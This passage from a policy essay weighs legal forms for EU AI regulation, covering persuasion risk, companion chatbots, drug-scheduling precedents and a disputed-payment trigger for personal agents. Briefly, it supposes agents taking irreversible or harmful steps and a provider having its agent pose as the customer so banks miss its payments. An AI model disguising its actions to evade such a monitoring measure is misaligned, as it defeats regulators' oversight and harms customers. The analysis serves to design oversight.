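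In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

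The field experiment, published 19 months later, makes the decision look more reasonable than it did at the time. But the criteria would exclude most harms to elections or mental health, however well documented, because such harms are gradual and hard to express in deaths or dollars. The criteria suit a list of possible catastrophes, so dropping persuasion from that list does not show that the risk is small.

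OpenAI could make this change alone, whereas the Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list only if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. But OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation by its most capable models.

### Which part of the gap is real

The two gaps require different decisions. The figures below are judgements, made the same way as in the earlier examples, and each is conditional on the rows above it.

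| Step | Hidden political steering | Adults' dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 1 | 1 |
| Use by the end of 2028 | 0.6 that a company covertly steers a widely used assistant on a political question in the EU | 0.8 that a tenth of EU adults turn to AI for emotional support every week |
| Serious harm by the end of 2030 | 0.05 that researchers show it probably changed an election result | 0.5 that health authorities in three member states document serious harm |
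| No adequate duties in existing law | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.015 | 0.28 |

A new legal category for political persuasion would be hard to justify at 1.5%, especially one broad enough to burden honest argument. Regular audits of the largest assistants would be cheaper and show whether the estimate for hidden steering should rise.

Companions lack a legal heading, and the Commission cannot add one by delegated act. At 28%, low-cost duties such as a protocol for suicidal users are easy to justify for adults as well as children. Limits on memory or simulated affection are harder to justify for adults, who may value those features, until studies that follow users over time show whether companions make people lonelier or lonely people choose companions.

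The EU's planned digital fairness rules may help adults somewhat. They are meant to protect consumers as well online as offline, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The KIDS Act may be the quicker route. Both of the AI Act's earlier additions came through bills already under negotiation, and legislators could use this one to extend the suicide protocol to users of every age.

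## Choosing a legal form that tolerates forecasting errors

Legislators cannot avoid forecasting errors, but they can limit the harm each error does. The estimated chance that the EU will need a new legal category is 22% for personal agents, 20% for AI-run research and 28% for companion chatbots. Each category would probably be unnecessary, but if the three needs are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one will arise.

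### The case for a plain list

A list of named uses, such as Annex III of the AI Act, is easy to defend. A company that sells CV-ranking software can read the annex and see that it has duties, and most companies need little legal advice to find out whether the annex covers them. Competitors with the same product face the same rules, because no official decides case by case who is dangerous. Elected politicians also agreed on every heading, whereas a vague general duty leaves the difficult choices to officials and judges.

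The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow gave the standard account of this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, sets out what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write because someone has to gather the information and decide in advance, but standards take more work to use because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court would say. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in similar ways, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

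One can extend this reasoning to a technology that keeps changing. A rule is the cheaper choice if

n × T × s > F,

where F is the extra cost of writing it, s is what it saves each company in legal advice, n is the number of companies that need to know the answer each year, and T is the number of years before the rule is out of date. Suppose a list entry costs €2 million to prepare and saves each company €10,000. It pays for itself after 200 companies, so if 100 companies a year enter the market, the entry has to last two years. An entry for CV screening probably would, but an entry describing one design of AI agent might not.

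Some critics think the Act already covers too much, which is another argument for keeping its lists short. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises over-regulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and argues that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic because they only bought time. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported in March 2026 that some scholars fear the duties will slow innovation, while others call them "guardrails, not barriers" and expect clear rules to make companies more confident. The Commission had estimated that compliance would cost a company at most €10,000, but later wrote that several of its cost estimates could be too low. If so, false alarms cost more than legislators assumed, and a forecast must be more probable to justify a new category.

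However, a closed list gives a company certainty only about today's law, not about the law that will apply when its product is ready. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, gives the example of general-purpose model developers, for whom legislators created a new category while negotiating the Act. A company that spends years developing a product might prefer a flexible test that it can apply at the start.

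### What each form costs when the forecast is wrong

| Legal form | If the forecast missed a danger | If the forecast was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Harm continues until legislators act | A narrow group carries the burden, perhaps for years |
| Faster list amendment | Harm continues for less time, if the use fits a heading | The same, unless officials can also remove entries easily |
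| Class definition | Few misses inside the class, but the danger may move outside it | Harmless members of the class carry duties too |
| General ban, with a list for inspectors | The harmful act is illegal from the start, but hard to detect and prove | Careful companies hold back because the boundary is unclear |
| Catch-all power | Harm continues until officials notice | One company suffers, suddenly |
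| Duties on developers | Smaller developers escape | Large companies pay, and most can afford it |
| Rebuttable threshold | Dangerous systems below the line escape | A company can argue its way out |
| Sunset clause | Protection may lapse too soon | The burden ends by itself |
| Duty that starts at a trigger | Harm occurs before the trigger fires | Companies pay almost nothing |

Faster amendment would be the smallest change to the AI Act. Cabral points to Article 6, which lets the Commission add, change or delete, by delegated act, the conditions under which a listed system escapes the high-risk duties. This power is separate from the power to add uses. The Commission could loosen an entry that burdens harmless products, or tighten one that lets dangerous products through, without changing the list. But it cannot use this power to add a new use, and no delegated act can add a new heading.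 To add a heading, legislators would have to reopen the Act or attach the change to another law on a related subject. Even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is an obstacle to the obvious remedy of letting the Commission add headings too. It allows legislators to delegate power only over the "non-essential elements" of a law, and requires them to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The Court of Justice treats an element as essential if settling it takes a political choice that belongs to the legislature. It annulled a Council decision on sea border patrols on that ground in 2012, partly because the decision gave border guards powers that interfere with people's rights. Deciding which areas of life the high-risk rules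 cover looks like a political choice of this kind.

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 sets much tighter limits on the powers it delegates. For example, the Commission may relax high-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products only where product safety law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.

Cabral would replace the closed list in Annex III with a test. Each provider would assess its system's risk to people's fundamental rights, and if the risk was high, the provider would have to meet the high-risk duties whatever the system's purpose. Systems now in Annex III would count as high-risk unless the provider showed otherwise. The law would then cover new uses from their first day, and a provider could avoid the high-risk classification by adding safeguards.

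The main objection is that companies would judge their own products. Cabral replies that the presumption would protect people from today's listed uses as well as the list does, that supervision can limit abuse, and that providers of unlisted systems currently have no reason to reduce risks. This is convincing for the listed uses, but for a new use, a company would have to declare its own product dangerous, and the authorities would have to find the companies that did not. Such a test probably depends on enforcement even more than a list does.

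Duties on developers don't depend on what a system is for, but the law must define which developers they cover. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good questions to ask of any threshold. But the legislature would have to pass any change the department recommends, so an outdated definition could survive several reviews.

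### Evidence from drug law

Governments have tried several of these forms against illegal drugs, because chemists alter molecules to get around lists of banned substances. In the mid-2010s, laboratories in China sold American buyers variants of the opioid fentanyl that were not on the US list of controlled drugs. When the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed one variant, sellers switched to another.

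In February 2018 the DEA adopted a class definition that placed in Schedule I, the strictest category, every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five specified changes to the molecule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement encounters with such variants fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The American rule was probably not the only cause, since China began controlling the whole class in May 2019. The class definition stopped sellers from escaping the law by changing a molecule slightly, but ordinary fentanyl, which had been a controlled drug for decades, continued to spread. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022.

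Government tests found that a few members of the class had little or no opioid effect, and researchers complained that Schedule I licensing hampered their search for treatments.

The 2018 order controlling variants of fentanyl was due to lapse after two years. Congress extended it repeatedly, then made the control permanent in July 2025. Legislators had to revisit it before each deadline, but few wanted to be seen legalising these drugs. A sunset clause is a weak protection against false alarms when the danger sounds frightening.

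Nitazenes are opioids that the Swiss company Ciba developed in the 1950s and never brought to market. They differ in structure from fentanyl, so the fentanyl class definition did not cover them. They began to appear in street drugs in 2019, soon after the American and Chinese controls. Some researchers think the controls encouraged the switch, though sellers had other reasons to look for new opioids, including a collapse in Afghan opium production after 2022. The DEA listed isotonitazene, then the best-known nitazene, in August 2020 and has added others since. Anyone could have identified the candidates earlier from 60-year-old chemistry papers, much as Costanzi and Koblentz found the gaps in the chemical weapons schedules.

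Britain went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016. The Act bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, with exemptions for alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines. The older drug schedules still exist and carry heavier penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure, with a general purpose criterion behind a set of lists, but the British ban depends on a substance's effect instead of its holder's purpose.

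In its November 2018 review of the Act, the Home Office reported that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling "legal highs", and that the share of adults who had used new psychoactive substances in the past year had fallen from 0.7% to 0.4%. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and the drugs remained common among homeless people. The Home Office could not separate the Act's effect from other causes.

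British courts also had trouble with the boundary. In August 2017 two prosecutions for selling nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because the gas is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument two months later. The government's advisers had concluded in 2016 that the ban did not cover poppers, because they affect the brain indirectly. A 2018 judgment held that indirect effects count, which left sellers of poppers unsure again whether they were breaking the law.

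Britain's strictest class of drugs had included two older nitazenes since the 1970s, and the blanket ban made supplying newer ones, such as isotonitazene, illegal before any British schedule named them. So Britain had no legal gap of the American kind, but the National Crime Agency still linked at least 400 deaths to nitazenes between June 2023 and January 2025. The government added 14 more nitazenes to the strictest class in March 2024 and extended the control to the whole chemical family in January 2025, which raised the maximum sentence for supply from seven years to life and made possession a crime.

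For AI, whether a law defines a category by structure or by effect matters more than whether its list is long or short. A structural feature, such as the amount of training compute, is easy to check, but companies can design around it. An effect, such as emotional dependence, is hard to design around but also hard to prove in court. The new laws on companion chatbots fall between the two because they define the product by how it behaves, which an inspector can test quickly.

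### Duties that wait for a trigger

A trigger is a measurable event, fixed in advance, that starts a legal duty or a review. Legislators can use one to adopt a category while the forecast is still uncertain and postpone most of the category's burden until the event occurs.

A simple calculation using the 22% estimate for personal agents illustrates the advantage. Suppose the duties would cost 30 units whether or not they proved necessary, and would avert a loss of 100 units if imposed in time. Suppose also that 60% of the loss would occur before the duties applied if legislators waited for harm before starting a bill, but only 25% would occur before a trigger fired. Monitoring would cost 1 unit, and there would be a 10% chance of the trigger firing when it should not.

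| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Start the duties now | 30 |
| Never adopt them | 0.22 × 100 = 22 |
| Begin a bill once harm appears | 0.22 × (30 + 60) = 19.8 |
| Adopt the duties now and start them at a trigger | 1 + 0.22 × (30 + 25) + 0.78 × 0.1 × 30 = 15.4 |

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on how much of the loss occurs before the trigger fires. The trigger works better than a late bill only if that share is below about 45%. A trigger based on recorded harm therefore suits damage that builds up over many small cases, and is nearly useless against a single disaster.

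### A worked trigger for personal agents

Suppose the EU adopted a law now for agents that can spend money or take other irreversible steps without asking. Providers would have to offer spending limits, make the agent ask before taking irreversible steps, and keep a record of what it did. These duties would take effect only when a specified trigger was met.

The measure would be the share of agents' payments that customers successfully dispute, divided by the same share for online card payments that people make themselves. The trigger would fire if this ratio was at least three in two consecutive half-years, with at least 100,000 agent payments in each. Because the measure is a ratio, a general rise in card fraud would not set off the trigger.

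Banks and other payment firms would supply the data. EU law already requires them to report fraud to their national authorities, and the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank publish the totals. Visa and Mastercard introduced special credentials for agents' payments in 2025, so a bank can in principle distinguish these payments from others. The European Banking Authority would publish the ratio twice a year, and no AI company would take part in calculating it.

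After a second high reading, the Commission would have a month to confirm it, and the duties would start six months later. A company that followed the published figures would have about 13 months' warning from the first high reading.

Forecasts would affect only the timing of the Commission's reviews of the trigger. Each year, a panel would estimate the probability that the trigger will be met by the end of each future half-year. The Commission would have to finish a review six months before the date at which that probability reaches 10%, and at least every two years regardless of the forecast. If the panel saw a 10% chance by December 2029, the review would be due in June 2029. The 10% threshold comes from the cost-loss rule, assuming a review costs a tenth as much as being unprepared when the duties start. Each review would check whether disputed payments still reflect the harm that agents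 do and whether technical standards are ready. If the panel were badly wrong, a review could come too early or up to two years late, but no duty would start or stop because of a forecast.

A company could challenge the Commission's confirmation before the EU's General Court within two months, for example over an error in the figures. The duties would start on time unless the court suspended them. A provider whose own agents had a ratio below 1.5 for a year could also apply for lighter duties, so the category would be rebuttable.

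A provider could game the ratio by having its agent enter the customer's card details as if the customer had typed them, so that the bank would not count the payment as an agent's. To prevent this, the law would need to require agents to identify themselves to payment firms from the first day, which would cost providers little. A provider could also lower the ratio by refunding unhappy customers before they went to their bank, but those customers would have their money back.

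The trigger needs a minimum number of payments because the ratio would be unreliable at first, when numbers are small. Suppose customers successfully dispute 2 in every 10,000 ordinary payments. If agents were no worse than people, 5,000 agent payments would produce one dispute on average, but there would be an 8% chance of three or more. With 100,000 payments, the average would be 20, and there would be almost no chance of 60, three times as many. Even if agents were twice as bad as people, the chance of reaching 60 in a half-year would be about one in 500.

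A worse weakness, which more data cannot fix, is that the measure covers only payments. It would not change if an agent emailed a medical file to the wrong person or deleted a firm's records. Legislators could add a second measure, such as complaints to data protection authorities, but each addition creates another way for the duties to start by mistake.

The design should satisfy Article 290 because the legislators themselves would have chosen the duties, the companies that carry them and the event that starts them. The Commission would check a published number. Legislators could probably also let it move the threshold by delegated act within stated limits, say between two and five. A clause that let the Commission start the duties once agents became "dangerous" would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. So would one that left the decision to a private testing organisation, because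 the Court of Justice has held since *Meroni* (1958) that EU institutions cannot delegate wide discretion to outside bodies.

### The conditional start date that lawmakers rejected

EU legislators considered and rejected a kind of trigger in 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of compliance tools such as technical standards and guidelines. The duties for Annex III uses would have started six months after the Commission decided that enough of these tools were available, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

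The Council preferred fixed dates in its position of 13 March 2026. Parliament's committees voted the same way five days later, by 101 votes to 9, "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* explains that companies have to plan investment and product development, and under the Commission's scheme they would not have known the date until the countdown began. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament approved the final deal on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

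Business groups disagreed on the dates. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted them to depend on standards and guidance, and the telecoms industry asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted fixed deadlines.

Legislators chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal as the fixed dates, so companies gained certainty without giving up any time. The public lost the chance of an earlier start. If legislators had kept the mechanism, the Annex III duties could have begun as early as late January 2027, ten months before the fixed date. In return, the fixed date protects the public only from another amendment. If the standards are late again, only a new law could move the date, though under a recital the Commission should have its support measures ready "in due time".

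A better trigger could avoid some faults of the rejected mechanism, which depended on the Commission's judgement of whether preparations were adequate. Outsiders could not calculate that judgement, and it measured readiness to comply rather than danger. The trigger for agents relies on a publicly available number and gives more notice. But a company still would not know which year its duties would begin, and legislators who disliked ten months of uncertainty might dislike several years of it even more.

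The same legislators have accepted one trigger, the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Developers can work out before a training run how much compute it will use, so they largely control when the duties start. Legislators are probably more willing to adopt a trigger that companies can predict.

### Staff to make any of it work

A legal form that tolerates forecasting errors still needs officials who notice them. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report asking experts in mid-2024 what would keep the AI Act up to date. They used a Policy Delphi, an anonymous survey in several rounds meant to map disagreement rather than produce agreement. They invited 203 people from academia, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

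Eighteen respondents answered the question about keeping the EU AI Act future-proof. Fifteen rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, and 14 said the same of updating the Act through delegated and implementing acts. Eleven rated technology-neutral definitions as important, 11 the Act's risk-based approach, and 9 regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. In the first round, 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and only about a third thought the Act's risk-based approach was likely to prove future-proof.

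The sample is tiny, only one industry respondent took part in the second round, and people who work on EU policy may favour more staff for EU bodies. But the respondents' first choice, more staff, still looks sound. Whichever legal form legislators choose, the AI Office needs people to run investigations, check disputed classifications and publish reviews on time. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The respondents' second choice looks less reliable, since the Commission has had the power to change the compute threshold for over two years and hasn't used it. One respondent had warned that past updates were slow.

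In the second round, 80% of respondents also disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. This is a reason to be cautious about Cabral's test, although a binding legal test is stricter than a voluntary code.

### Matching forms to capabilities

Personal agents suit a class defined by what the agent has authority to do, combined with a trigger, because the likely harm is many small losses that banks already count.

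Rules for AI-run research need a different design. The harm might come from a single unreleased model, so a rule triggered by recorded harm could take effect after most of the loss. Reporting duties on the few largest developers are light enough to start now, and they would supply the data for a trigger based on capability. The waiting period before a new model works on its successor could then start when outside assessors, with a legal right to the evidence, find research running at three times its earlier pace. A threshold of two would be too close to METR's existing estimate for Anthropic to tell clearly whether it had been crossed. Even with a threshold of three, the law should require two successive readings at or above it.

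Hidden political steering, with an estimate of 1.5%, justifies audits but not a new category. The protocol for suicidal users of companion chatbots can start at once. If legislators also want to limit memory or simulated affection for adults before the evidence on loneliness is settled, they should give those limits an expiry date. A sunset clause is more likely to work here than it was with fentanyl, because many users would want the features back.

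| Capability | Duties to start now | Duties to hold back | What limits a forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agents | Agents identify themselves to payment firms | Spending limits, approval of irreversible steps, records | Trigger based on disputed payments |
| AI-run research | Largest developers report internal use and admit assessors | Waiting period before a new model works on its successor | Trigger based on the pace of research, with a yearly review of definitions |
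| Hidden political steering | Audits of the largest assistants | A new category | Existing general ban on manipulation |
| Companion chatbots for adults | Protocol for suicidal users | Limits on memory and simulated affection | Definition based on behaviour, with a sunset clause on any limits |
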